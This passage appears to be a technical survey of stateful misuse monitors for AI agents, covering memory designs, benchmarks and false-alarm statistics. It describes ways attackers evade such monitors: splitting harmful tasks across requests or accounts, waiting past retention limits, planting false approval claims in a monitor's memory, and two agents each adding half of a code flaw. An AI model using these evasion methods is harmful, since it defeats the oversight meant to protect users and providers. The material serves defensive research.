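On a mixed set of 336 cases, the checklist caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 72.0% for the 20-entry buffer and 44.6% for judging sessions separately. Its advantage over the buffer is small, and it covers only attacks that experts have already broken into parts.

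Because ticks never disappear, false alarms may also build up. Over a year, an honest web developer might ask for a login form, an email template and hosting instructions. Deleting old ticks would reduce these false alarms, but it would also help a patient attacker avoid detection. The tests don't cover such long histories, and they assume that the attacker uses a single account.

### Which accounts belong together?

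An attacker with five accounts can collect one part on each, so a separate checklist for each account would never be complete. To catch this, the provider has to link the accounts or compare requests regardless of who sent them, as Brown and colleagues do.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes account linking on a large scale. Anthropic found three campaigns in which AI companies used Claude's answers to train their own models. Together, the campaigns made more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Many of the prompts looked harmless individually, but variations of them arrived tens of thousands of times. Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and other technical evidence. In one campaign, accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times.

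Such campaigns left much more evidence than a six-request attack, but they were still hard to stop. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed their requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

Links between accounts can also be wrong. Hundreds of employees may share an office's network address, and combining their histories could make unrelated actions look like an attack. To reduce this risk, a monitor could use a shared address only to select which fragments to read together, and block someone only if the fragments themselves contain evidence of an attack.

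### The privacy cost

Stored fragments may contain medical records, legal advice or trade secrets, and a monitor has to keep some of them before there is good reason to suspect whoever wrote them. Liao and colleagues list consent, access control and auditing among the problems a provider would have to solve before using their system.

In 2026, Anthropic required customers of its most capable models to let it keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Its reason was that some attacks become visible only across several requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. After that period, Anthropic would delete the data automatically unless a safety investigation or the law required keeping it.

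The rule prevented many banks, healthcare providers and law firms from using the models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped it less than three months after introducing it.

Attackers can also wait out a time limit, as they can a decaying score. If the monitor deletes evidence after 30 days, a six-step attack with 31 days between steps would take 155 days. That might be too slow for most criminals but not for a patient spy. Keeping only suspicious fragments past the limit would protect most users' privacy, but the monitor would again lose the fragments that look harmless.

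OpenAI is testing a system meant to detect misuse across related interactions without retaining customers' data. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. If it carries only a score from one interaction to the next, it will have the weaknesses of a running score, and nobody will be able to check an alarm against the earlier text.

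## Summaries written by language models

A monitor that stores selected fragments keeps their exact wording but loses everything else. A language model can instead summarize many steps in a short text, which the monitor keeps as its state. The table compares four kinds of text that a monitor can read before it judges the next action.

| State | What enters | What the monitor rewrites | What it can no longer recover |
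|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | Every request, action and result | Nothing | Nothing that was in the log |
| Recent window | The latest few steps | Nothing | Everything older than the window |
| Running summary | The old summary and the latest step | The whole summary, at every update | Any detail that one update left out |
| Separate safety memory | The old memory and the latest step | Notes on the user's aim and on warning signs | Any detail that seemed irrelevant to safety |

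A monitor that keeps the whole conversation loses no information, but it has to reread the conversation before every action. Over T steps of n tokens each, it reads nT(T + 1)/2 tokens, or about 5 million for 100 steps of 1,000 tokens. Over the same run, a monitor that reads only a 1,000-token summary and the latest step reads 200,000 tokens and writes another 100,000 in updated summaries.

### Rereading everything

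*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* tests a small language model that judges all the requests so far each time a new one arrives. Its test collection, DecomposedHarm, has 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering models, each with a version split into harmless-looking requests. The split tasks succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. With a carefully written prompt, the monitor reached a defense success rate of 93%, better than the guard model Llama Guard 4 or OpenAI's o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%.

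The monitor also remained effective when attackers inserted large numbers of random tasks. It rereads the full conversation, so the insertions don't remove any evidence. If it read only the last ten requests, ten insertions would hide the start of an attack.

The work calls this kind of defense "surprisingly easy", but its results come from 2025 models, and later tests on longer agent runs look much less encouraging. *BraveGuard* gave language models complete records of an agent that used files, a browser and a command line. When the agent was based on GPT-5.5, the monitor GPT-5.4 flagged 85% of harmful runs, and the published scores imply it also flagged about 57% of harmless ones. Its accuracy was 74%, no better than it would have been if it had flagged every run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 53% of harmful runs and about 29% of harmless ones.

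Off-the-shelf guard models found only 20% of the harmful runs on average. Training three guard models on complete agent runs raised this to 91%, but they flagged about 42% of harmless runs. Newer models may do better, but the guard models in these tests had the entire history and still made many errors, so missing memory can't explain those errors.

### One action or the whole history?

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared a monitor that sees only an agent's current message or tool call with one that also rereads everything the same agent wrote or did before. Both monitors used GPT-5 Nano, a small model, to give each message or tool call a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and blocked it if the score reached a threshold.

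The monitors watched GPT-5.4 agents fix bugs in a shared code repository. In one attack, a single agent secretly added a security flaw while fixing its bug. The last column counts the actions wrongly blocked across 50 harmless tasks.

| Threshold | Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 72% | 0 |
| 0.5 | One action | 12% | 27 |
| 0.5 | Whole history | 12% | 31 |
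| 0.8 | One action | 20% | 10 |
| 0.8 | Whole history | 24% | 5 |
| 0.9 | One action | 30% | 3 |
| 0.9 | Whole history | 32% | 4 |

With 50 attack runs per setting, these differences between the two monitors could be due to chance. At a threshold of 0.5, the one-action monitor interrupted 14 of the 50 harmless tasks, but the agents usually found another way to do the same work, so their success rate didn't change measurably.

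History probably added so little because a single edit often reveals this attack. An edit that runs text from an outside source as code is suspicious no matter what came before it.

In another attack, two agents each contributed a harmless-looking half of the flaw. For example, one agent moved the code for opening files into a new function, left out the check that blocks forbidden folders, and added a comment saying that callers would do the check. The other agent called the function without checking. This kind of attack succeeded in 30% of runs without a monitor, 30% with the one-action monitor and 34% with the history monitor. The history monitor kept a separate log for each agent, so neither log contained both edits. Longer logs for each agent wouldn't have helped, but a shared log would at least have contained both edits.

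### Summaries of summaries

Some misuse is visible only across many separate interactions. Someone who asks an agent to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for such patterns when people use Claude to operate computers.

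A language model first summarizes each interaction, reducing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images to a few hundred tokens about what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from a single user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, assigns a level of harm, and cites typical interactions. A human reviewer who agrees that the report indicates misuse then opens the cited originals and a random sample of others.

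A hundred interactions of 200,000 tokens each total 20 million tokens, but 300-token summaries of them total only 30,000. Keeping the latest 30,000 tokens of the original text instead wouldn't cover even one interaction. The reports can also reveal harms that nobody listed in advance. For example, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, though its instructions didn't mention them.

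Anthropic staff compared summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the originals. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful. But if an attack has six parts and each summary independently has a 98% chance of being complete, there is only an 89% chance that all six are complete. The raters also judged each summary against its own interaction, so they may not have counted a summary as incomplete for omitting a file name that became important a week later.

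Sumers and colleagues don't say how many misuse campaigns the reports missed. The review process would rarely reveal these misses, because reviewers opened the originals only after a report raised suspicion. As described so far, the method also isn't an online monitor, since it leads to warnings and bans instead of blocking the next action.

### A memory kept only for safety

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, present a monitor that does block actions. Its original name was MAGE, and it is now called ShadowMem. Before each action aₜ, a language model M rewrites the memory using the old memory and the last completed step s, which includes the agent's action, its result and any new instruction from the user:

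mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁).

A judge then reads only the new memory mₜ and the proposed action, and decides whether to allow the action. The agent never sees the memory.

In one test, an attacker asks the agent to find a strategy document, look up an outside contact and email the document to that person. After the search, the memory records that the document is confidential. After the lookup, it records that the contact works for a possible competitor. The judge allows both steps but blocks the email.

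The same small model, Qwen3-4B, writes the memory and acts as judge. Wang and colleagues trained it by trial and error, rewarding the judge for correct decisions. They rewarded each memory for the current decision and for later ones:

reward for mₜ = Σ γ^(k−t) × [decision k is correct], for all k from t to the end of the run.

The bracketed term is 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise. Setting γ = 0 removes the later terms, and the model then tends to discard clues that don't matter yet. With this setting, 12.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.3% at the default of 0.25. At the default, a correct decision five turns later adds only about a thousandth as much reward as an immediate one. Setting γ = 0.99 gave distant decisions nearly full weight, but training became unstable and 16.7% of attacks succeeded.

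The next table compares the memory with a judge that reads the full history. Every attack in this test succeeded without a monitor.

| What the judge reads | Training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | None | 62.5% | 79.2% | 12,900 |
| Full history | Judge | 16.7% | 77.8% | 12,900 |
| Memory | None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7,300 |
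| Memory | Judge only | 12.5% | 88.9% | 6,700 |
| Memory | Judge and memory writer | 8.3% | 94.4% | 7,000 |

Without training, the version with a memory blocked everything. After training, it did better than the full-history judge on both attacks and harmless work, and used about half as many tokens. However, all the attack rates are multiples of 1/24, which suggests the test had only 24 attacks, so the difference between 16.7% and 8.3% may be just two attacks.

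When attackers hid instructions in web pages and other tool results, the memory reduced their average success rate from 49.3% to 0.7%, while a trained full-history judge reduced it to 5.4%. The agent completed 59.5% of harmless tasks with the memory and 51.4% with the full-history judge.

Wang and colleagues argue that a judge with only the latest step would miss gradual attacks, but they don't measure how well a judge with a longer window would do. The chained attacks took 3.4 turns on average and 24 at most, so a window of 24 turns could have held each one. The results therefore support summarizing for safety over giving a small model the raw text, but they don't show that the memory works over hundreds of steps.

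Shortening the memory eventually made results worse. Training penalized memories longer than 2,500 characters, and doubling this penalty raised attack success from 8.3% to 20.8% and reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 83.3%.

### When the attacker helps write the summary

A summary, unlike a counter, can contain an attacker's words, because it may include anything an agent reads or receives. In one test by Wang and colleagues, attackers claimed that the security team had approved sharing a document. The untrained model recorded this claim as a fact, while the trained model recorded it as a warning sign because nothing in the conversation supported it.

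When attackers tried to manipulate both the memory and the judge in this way, 12.5% of the chained attacks succeeded against the trained memory and 25.0% against the trained full-history judge. Success against the trained memory rose to 25.0% when attackers could read it after each failed attempt and used a strong coding agent to rewrite their requests.

In one of these attacks, the attacker aimed to delete a confidential strategy document. The memory had recorded that the document was marked confidential and shared with two colleagues, and had identified the deletion as a cover-up. In a new request, the attacker explained all of this in advance, describing the file as an outdated export and saying that the colleagues already had access to the approved copy. The monitor accepted the story because nothing in the trace contradicted it. A longer or more accurate summary wouldn't have helped,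 but checking the company's list of approved copies might have.

The same method never succeeded with instructions hidden in tool results. In those attacks, the user's original request was still genuine, so the monitor could detect actions unrelated to it.

### Compressing after the run is over

A running summary has to drop details before the monitor knows how the run ends. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by waiting for the complete run. A language model called the Compressor then reads everything and produces 16 vectors (lists of numbers) instead of a written summary. Another model, the Reader, then judges the full text with these vectors attached.

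TRACE therefore doesn't replace the history with a small state. It also needed 31.9 gigabytes of graphics memory in one test, compared with 16.8 for MAGE. But its results suggest how much a monitor loses by summarizing as it goes.

With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, TRACE correctly classified 91.6% of runs in the agent-safety collection ASSEBench, compared with 83.1% for MAGE and 80.2% for a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the full text. On R-Judge, whose runs are short, all three scored between 92% and 94%.

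Hong and colleagues also sorted long texts by where the evidence of harm appeared. The table shows the share of unsafe cases each method found, with a margin of error of about four to seven percentage points.

| Method | A few clues in much harmless text | Early clue, much later consequence | Parts that are harmful only together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, ordinary fine-tuning | 45% | 39% | 35% |
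| MAGE | 50% | 36% | 33% |
| TRACE | 61% | 63% | 61% |

MAGE comes closest to TRACE when a few clues are suspicious on their own. It falls far behind when a clue matters only because of something that comes later, as in most multi-step attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning on the full text did about as badly as MAGE in those cases, even though the model's input contained every clue.

In a separate length test, Hong and colleagues split texts of over 8,000 words into paragraphs and put the most relevant ones first. As they added the less relevant paragraphs, TRACE's safety score fell only from about 79% to 76%, while MAGE's fell from 78% to 55%. The fine-tuned model ended below 50%. This order is especially hard for a running memory, which has to preserve the important evidence through thousands of words of less relevant text. A window of recent text would do even worse, because it would contain only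 the less relevant paragraphs.

The ordinary fine-tuned model scored 92.4% on R-Judge without any vectors, compared with 93.4% for TRACE. Removing the vectors from TRACE reduced its accuracy to 47.9%, but this drop doesn't show that the task requires them, because most of TRACE's Reader stays fixed during training and depends on the vectors.

### What the writer of a summary has to know

Hong and colleagues also work out when a compressed state S can replace the full run τ. They assume that hidden risk factors Z determine whether the run is unsafe. If S and τ imply the same probabilities for Z, they imply the same probability that the run is unsafe. If they don't, the error is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of Z, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any single event under the two distributions. A distance of 0.05 would change the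 estimated risk by at most five percentage points. Hong and colleagues don't expect exact agreement in practice and haven't measured the distance.

A summary can describe the run so far accurately and still omit details that an online monitor will need later. In the customer-file example, the summary "no data have left the company" would be correct after three steps of both trace A and trace C, but it leaves out the name of the copied file, which the monitor needs to judge the upload.

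The model writing the summary only has to identify which differences between histories could affect a later decision. If the rule is that customer data must not leave, the instruction "list every file that now holds customer data" produces a sufficient summary, provided that the model follows it correctly. The model doesn't have to predict an upload, whether it comes in the next step or a thousand steps later.

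Without such a rule, the writer has to guess. Space can also run out. Hong and colleagues limited MAGE's memory to 512 tokens. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, that is at most about 8,800 bits, and readable prose holds far less. An agent may have read any subset of 10,000 records, and recording which ones takes 10,000 bits, so a memory of this size can't represent every possible subset.

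Repeatedly rewriting a summary can also lose details. If each update has a 98% chance of preserving a particular detail, the detail remains after 50 updates only 36% of the time. In a system with two layers of summaries, the detail goes through only two rewrites and is kept 96% of the time. A designer can also forbid the model to rewrite certain entries, such as approvals or the sources of files, and have ordinary software update them.

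*ORBIT* describes a defense in which a separate model summarized every tool result and the agent saw only the summaries. The share of bugs that the agents fixed fell by 9.2 percentage points, which Hagag and colleagues attribute to lost information. The summarizing model presumably couldn't tell which details the agent would need to fix the bug.

### Does a longer context solve the problem?

If the whole run fits into a model's context, the monitor doesn't have to decide what to discard. This removes one cause of missed attacks, but the model still has to find the evidence and connect it, as the judges in *BraveGuard* had to even with complete runs. In Azarafrooz's tests, a monitor with a 50-entry buffer caught more of the rewritten attacks than one with the full log, although the log fit easily into the context. Training improved the guard models in *BraveGuard*, and better models may also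 help.

A longer context also contains only what the operator puts into it. It could have held both halves of the flaw in *ORBIT*, but only if the operator had combined the two agents' logs. No context is long enough to hold all the traffic of a provider with millions of users, so something still has to select or summarize that traffic.

A monitor can keep the full log on disk and give the judge a summary with references to the original passages, as Sumers and colleagues do for human reviewers. The judge can then recover details missing from the summary, but it will look them up only if something in the summary or the proposed action prompts it to. In the customer-file example, "tidied the working folder" might not prompt a lookup, whereas "copied a file to `tmp.csv` and renamed it `report.txt`" probably would.

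## How to test whether a monitor's state is sufficient

If a rule specifies the correct decision in every case, a designer can count the states a monitor needs. Most monitors based on language models have no such rule, so the designer has to test whether their state is sufficient. An ordinary detection score isn't enough, because a monitor can catch many attacks without using its memory and can miss others even when its memory holds everything it needs.

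### Does a judge without memory fail?

Before testing a monitor's memory on a benchmark, the designer should run a judge that sees only the current step. If this judge does well, the benchmark mostly measures how well a monitor recognizes suspicious steps.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested such a judge on 1,165 agent runs in which a user's task arrives in pieces. About half of the tasks were harmful. Gemma 4 26B reached an AUROC of 0.90 when it saw only the agent's current message, and 0.95 when it reread the whole conversation before judging the same message. With at most 10% of harmless runs flagged, the judge caught 78% of attacks without memory and 94% with the full history.

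Memory added fairly little because the agent's responses could still look harmful on their own, even though the attacker had split up the requests. In one run, the agent wrote an email designed to steal passwords, which is suspicious even without the history.

A judge without memory may also fail just because it is weak. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that the guard model Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of only 0.60 on single questions from split-up tasks, and 0.76 after training on examples of the same attack. The check therefore needs a strong judge that has seen similar attacks.

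If the judge does too well, the designer can keep only the attacks it misses, or rewrite the ones it catches until it misses them too, as Azarafrooz did with a judge of single sessions. Building attacks and harmless runs from the same steps is safer, because then no monitor without memory can tell them apart, as in the example of the assistant with clients X and Y.

### Pairs that need opposite decisions

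Traces A and C from the customer-file example make a good test pair. The tester runs the monitor on the first three steps of each, saves its state, removes the monitor's access to the logs and files, and then shows it the upload. The monitor passes if it blocks the upload in A and allows it in C.

The tester should count a pair only if both decisions are right. A monitor that blocks every upload gets half of the individual decisions right but no pairs. If the monitor is in the same state after both histories, it blocks with the same probability p in both cases. If its two choices are independent, it gets the pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

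Choi and colleagues built such pairs of histories from their permission model. In each pair, the same revocation invalidates a later request in one history but not the other.

The test ran four open models (Qwen3.6, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and Mistral Small 4) on 16 pairs each. A fixed program reduced every history to an extract of at most 256 tokens. In one version, the models also received a trusted decision on the current request. In another, they received a placebo in the same format, based only on the request and the time. A separate test gave GPT-5.6 either an extract or the full history.

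| Model | What it could read | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Four open models | Extract | 0, 0, 0 and 2 of 16 |
| Four open models | Extract and placebo decision | 0 of 16 for each |
| Four open models | Extract and trusted decision | 16, 16, 16 and 15 of 16 |
| GPT-5.6 | Extract | 0 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 | Full history | 30 of 32 |

GPT-5.6 received identical extracts within every pair and got half of the individual decisions right (32 of 64). The pair score shows that the extract had lost the information needed, while the individual score alone could also be explained by a weak model struggling with a hard task. With the full history, the same model made only two errors in 64 decisions.

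The trusted decision contains the answer, so the open models' success shows only that they can use an answer they are given. The sample is also small, so even a model that gets all 16 pairs right could have a true success rate of about 80%.

### Wrong answers from a good memory

In another experiment, Choi and colleagues had Qwen and Gemma write the memory themselves. Each model processed a history in eight steps, receiving only its previous memory and eight new events at each step. The memory could hold up to 1,024 tokens, which was always enough for an exact list of the current grants. The researchers then revealed a revocation and a request.

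| What the model had before the revocation | Qwen, pairs correct (of 96) | Gemma, pairs correct (of 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own memory | 57 | 61 |
| Full history | 90 | 86 |
| Exact list of grants | 94 | 88 |

They also had a program apply the permission rules to each saved memory, to find out whether errors came from the memory or the final decision. The program tried four possible revocations, each followed by a request. A pair of memories passed if the program got the right result every time.

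Gemma's memories passed in 30 of the 32 pairs that involved expiring grants. But Gemma itself answered only 15 of those 30 pairs correctly, even though the program could get the right results from the same text. With Qwen, the problem was more often the memories themselves, which were readable but failed at least one of the four trials in 19 of its 32 expiry pairs.

A strict check can also make a memory look worse than it is. In the pairs where one revocation cancels further grants, all of Gemma's memories failed because they kept some grants without the earlier grants that those depended on. When the program discarded those entries, the remaining entries gave the right results in 31 of 32 pairs.

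A designer can test a monitor in the same way by saving its state and having a program or a stronger judge make the decision from it. Four trials can't prove that a memory is sufficient, because some other sequence of events might expose a missing detail.

The result also depends on whether the tester scores decisions or damage. In 128 runs, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions when it could act freely, and all eight took effect. In another 128 runs, a separate gate with the exact permission records blocked all eight of its unauthorized attempts. Qwen got no pairs right in either set, so a report that counted only damage would have hidden its poor decisions.

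### Putting the missing item back

If a monitor misses an attack because its state lost an item, restoring that item should correct the decision. But any added text might change a model's answer, so the tester also needs to run the monitor with irrelevant text of the same length in place of the item.

Mehrotra and colleagues developed this test for working agents in a framework called LACUNA. They first gave each model all the earlier results it needed and excluded any model-task pair that scored below 75% accuracy. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, scored only 4% on an addition task with nothing missing, so its later errors on that task would be little evidence about memory.

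In one LACUNA task, an agent alternated between storing a four-digit number and recalling an earlier one. It could see only its last four results, but the number it had to recall could be older. The researchers compared three versions of the steps whose answer was no longer visible. They ran four models on three instances of the task, for 12 runs per version.

| Added before the answer | Correct answers |
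|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.3% |
| The missing number | 100% |
| An irrelevant number of the same length | 0% |

Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the 11.3% to lucky guesses, but a blind guess at a four-digit number is right only about once in 10,000 attempts, so the models probably had some clue. This hardly affects the comparison between the missing number and the irrelevant one.

Comparing against irrelevant text matters more when a wrong input can still lead to a right answer. In a task that asks for the largest of several numbers, accuracy was 64% with nothing added, 71% with irrelevant numbers added and 100% with the missing numbers restored. Without the comparison, a tester would credit the restored numbers with the whole 36-point gain, even though irrelevant numbers alone raised accuracy by 7 points.

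The test can also reveal a poor choice of what to keep. In the addition task, an agent had enough room for all sixteen results it might need. It scored 41% with a rule that discarded the least recently used result, because the rule sometimes kept older results that no later step could need. Restoring the missing results raised the score to 93%, the same as keeping the latest sixteen. Adding irrelevant numbers instead raised it only to 44%.

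One lost result can cause many later errors. In a 64-step addition run, 19 errors occurred at steps with a missing input. Another 26 occurred because the agent correctly added numbers that were already wrong. The agent made no arithmetic errors.

LACUNA tests agents doing their own work, so applying the method to monitors is an inference. The table shows how a tester might interpret the results when a monitor makes a wrong decision.

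| With the full history | With the missing item restored | With irrelevant text added | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Wrong | The state lost the item |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The judge overlooks the item in a long history |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The judge reasons poorly about the evidence |
| Right | Right | Right | Any added text changes the decision |

A monitor has only a few possible answers, so it can easily give the right one for the wrong reason. When a tester restores a missing step to an attack history, the monitor might block the upload only because the extra text makes it more cautious, and this would look like a successful repair. The tester should therefore restore the corresponding step in both histories of a pair, which is the copy of `customers.csv` in trace A and the copy of `status.txt` in trace C. The monitor should then block the upload only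 in A.

### False alarms per step, session and user

If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of p per step becomes 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for a session of n steps. The same formula converts a rate per session into a rate per user. The table uses 50 steps per session and 250 sessions per user per year.

| Harmless steps flagged | Harmless sessions with an alarm | Harmless users with an alarm in a year |
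|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 71% |
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 12% |

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. A security researcher may trigger dozens while most other users trigger none, so fewer users may be affected than the table suggests. Clustering doesn't change the total number of false alarms. With 10,000 such users, a rate of 0.5% per session produces 12,500 a year.

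*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) sets thresholds by session because a single false alarm can interrupt harmless work. The monitor is a small recurrent network that reads a language model's internal activations and carries a fixed-size state from token to token. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions at a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in the calibration data.

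One of the language models tested for comparison flagged none of these sessions. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.12%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. At that rate, about a quarter of users with 250 sessions a year would have at least one false alarm in that year.

### Harmless cases that resemble attacks

The false-alarm rate depends on the kind of harmless work being monitored. With the same thresholds, the monitor by Alfano and colleagues flagged 5.4% of the harmless runs in their main test set and 5.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, both about ten times the rate for ordinary coding. A report should therefore give separate rates for ordinary work and for harmless work that resembles an attack.

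Testers can also choose the wrong harmless cases. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) corrects this mistake. The first version measured false alarms on sessions in which an attacker had poisoned the agent's memory but no data had leaked. The follow-up used 4,160 ordinary sessions in which an agent looked up notes and emailed a status update to its team. The detector flagged 24.7% of the sessions in which looking up notes was optional and 57.6% of those in which it was required.

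Pramod and colleagues built especially close matches by copying harmful runs until just before the agent's first harmful action, then having the agent refuse instead. With most models, monitors told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these runs. Whether these flags count as errors depends on the monitor's purpose. The agent did nothing wrong, so there was no action to block, but a provider may still want to know that a user made the request.

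### Was the alarm in time?

An alarm after the upload can't bring the data back, so Pramod and colleagues checked whether the first alarm came after the agent's first harmful commitment but before it completed the harmful task. The table shows the results for split-up tasks with Gemma 4 26B when at most 10% of harmless runs were flagged.

| What the judge does | Attacks caught at any time | First alarm in this window |
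|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| Reads everything and judges the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| Reads everything and judges the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes suspicious passages and then scores them | 93% | 50% |

Most alarms outside the window came too early, which isn't necessarily bad because an early alarm still prevents the harm. Pramod and colleagues read 21 early alarms and often found preparatory steps. Only one alarm had no harmful content before it.

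Harmless sessions that begin the same way as an attack can help determine whether an early alarm is justified. If the monitor stops an attack after three steps that also begin many harmless sessions, it will stop those sessions too. In that case, its alarm was not based on evidence specific to the attack.

The designer must also fix the threshold before the final test. The columns above use the thresholds that worked best on the test data, and these thresholds can differ between columns. When Pramod and colleagues chose thresholds on separate data, the share of first alarms in the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

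### Lengths and waits the designer didn't tune for

A monitor can pass a test just because the attack is short. For instance, the decaying score that Wu and colleagues tested would have looked perfect if they had tried only the shortest wait.

The final test should include attack lengths and waiting times that the designer didn't use for tuning. For example, a designer who tuned a monitor with up to 20 harmless steps between attack steps could test it with 50, 200 and 1,000. The test should vary time as well as the number of steps, because some monitors delete evidence after a day or a month. It should also include waits just beyond every limit in the monitor's design, since an attacker who knows a limit will wait just past it.

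Published tests often do much less than this. One version of the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues adds a harmless request in about half of the gaps between harmful ones, or only about three in a typical seven-request task.

Alfano and colleagues found that detection became less accurate when more text came before the step in question. Length alone may not explain the decline, because long runs also differ in content and only 29 of them reached 128,000 tokens.

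### Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses to test whether a provider can recognize a user who splits a dangerous question into harmless-looking ones. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge to make them more harmful. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, Claude refused to answer it, and weaker models usually got it wrong. This left 50 biology questions out of 4,800 candidates, and the team added some on cybersecurity.

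These filters ensure that the attacker needs the strong model. GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, mainly because it refused to answer. When a weak model split each question into parts and combined GPT-5's answers, the result was correct 50.6% of the time.

To test detection, the researchers sampled 10 to 400 past questions from a simulated user. Their monitor kept the 30 most suspicious and had a language model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 for single questions to 0.86 for users. With the trained version of Llama Guard 3, the AUROC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit of the memory depended heavily on the judging model. Adding many harmless questions still caused far more false alarms with every model.

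The harmless users in this test also split up questions about hazardous subjects, but their questions are ones that leading models are willing to answer. The test is therefore suitably difficult, but it doesn't measure how often the monitor would flag ordinary customers. The detection results also cover each sampled history as a whole, so they don't show how many answers an attacker would get before the alarm. The tasks involve no tools or files, so a monitor could do well without tracking data or the order of actions.

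The benchmark also assumes that each user has only one account. Its per-user detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a monitor catches attacks spread across many accounts, which Brown and colleagues studied later.

### PASTABench

*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a monitor stops an agent at the right moment. It contains 1,139 simulated runs in settings such as kitchens, laboratories and offices, each labeled with the first sign of danger and the step at which harm becomes irreversible. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B stopped a flight-booking agent when the agent reached the payment page at round 2, although the first real warning, a mismatched name, came at round 6.

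Across 16 models, an average of 47% of alarms came before the first sign of danger and fewer than 1% came too late. GPT-4o had the best overall score, stopping the agent in the right window and naming the right type of risk in 40.7% of runs. It may have had an advantage because it produced the first set of labels, although human reviewers agreed with 90.4% of them.

Sun and colleagues then replaced telling words, such as "knife" with "culinary implement". This moved 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's early alarms into the right window, but only 27 of the open model QwQ-32B's. They conclude that Gemini follows the developing situation better. But the result also suggests that many of Gemini's original alarms depended on single words, while QwQ-32B may have stopped early for other reasons. Replacing such words would also help check whether a judge without memory fails.

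PASTABench can't measure false alarms per session, because every run contains a hazard. It also doesn't test limited memory, since the monitor rereads the whole history at each step. Its hazards come from a careless agent, so it doesn't test attackers who hide their actions or wait until earlier steps have dropped out of the monitor's memory. A tester could reuse the runs to test limited memory by adding harmless runs with the same openings and limiting the monitor to a fixed amount of state between steps.
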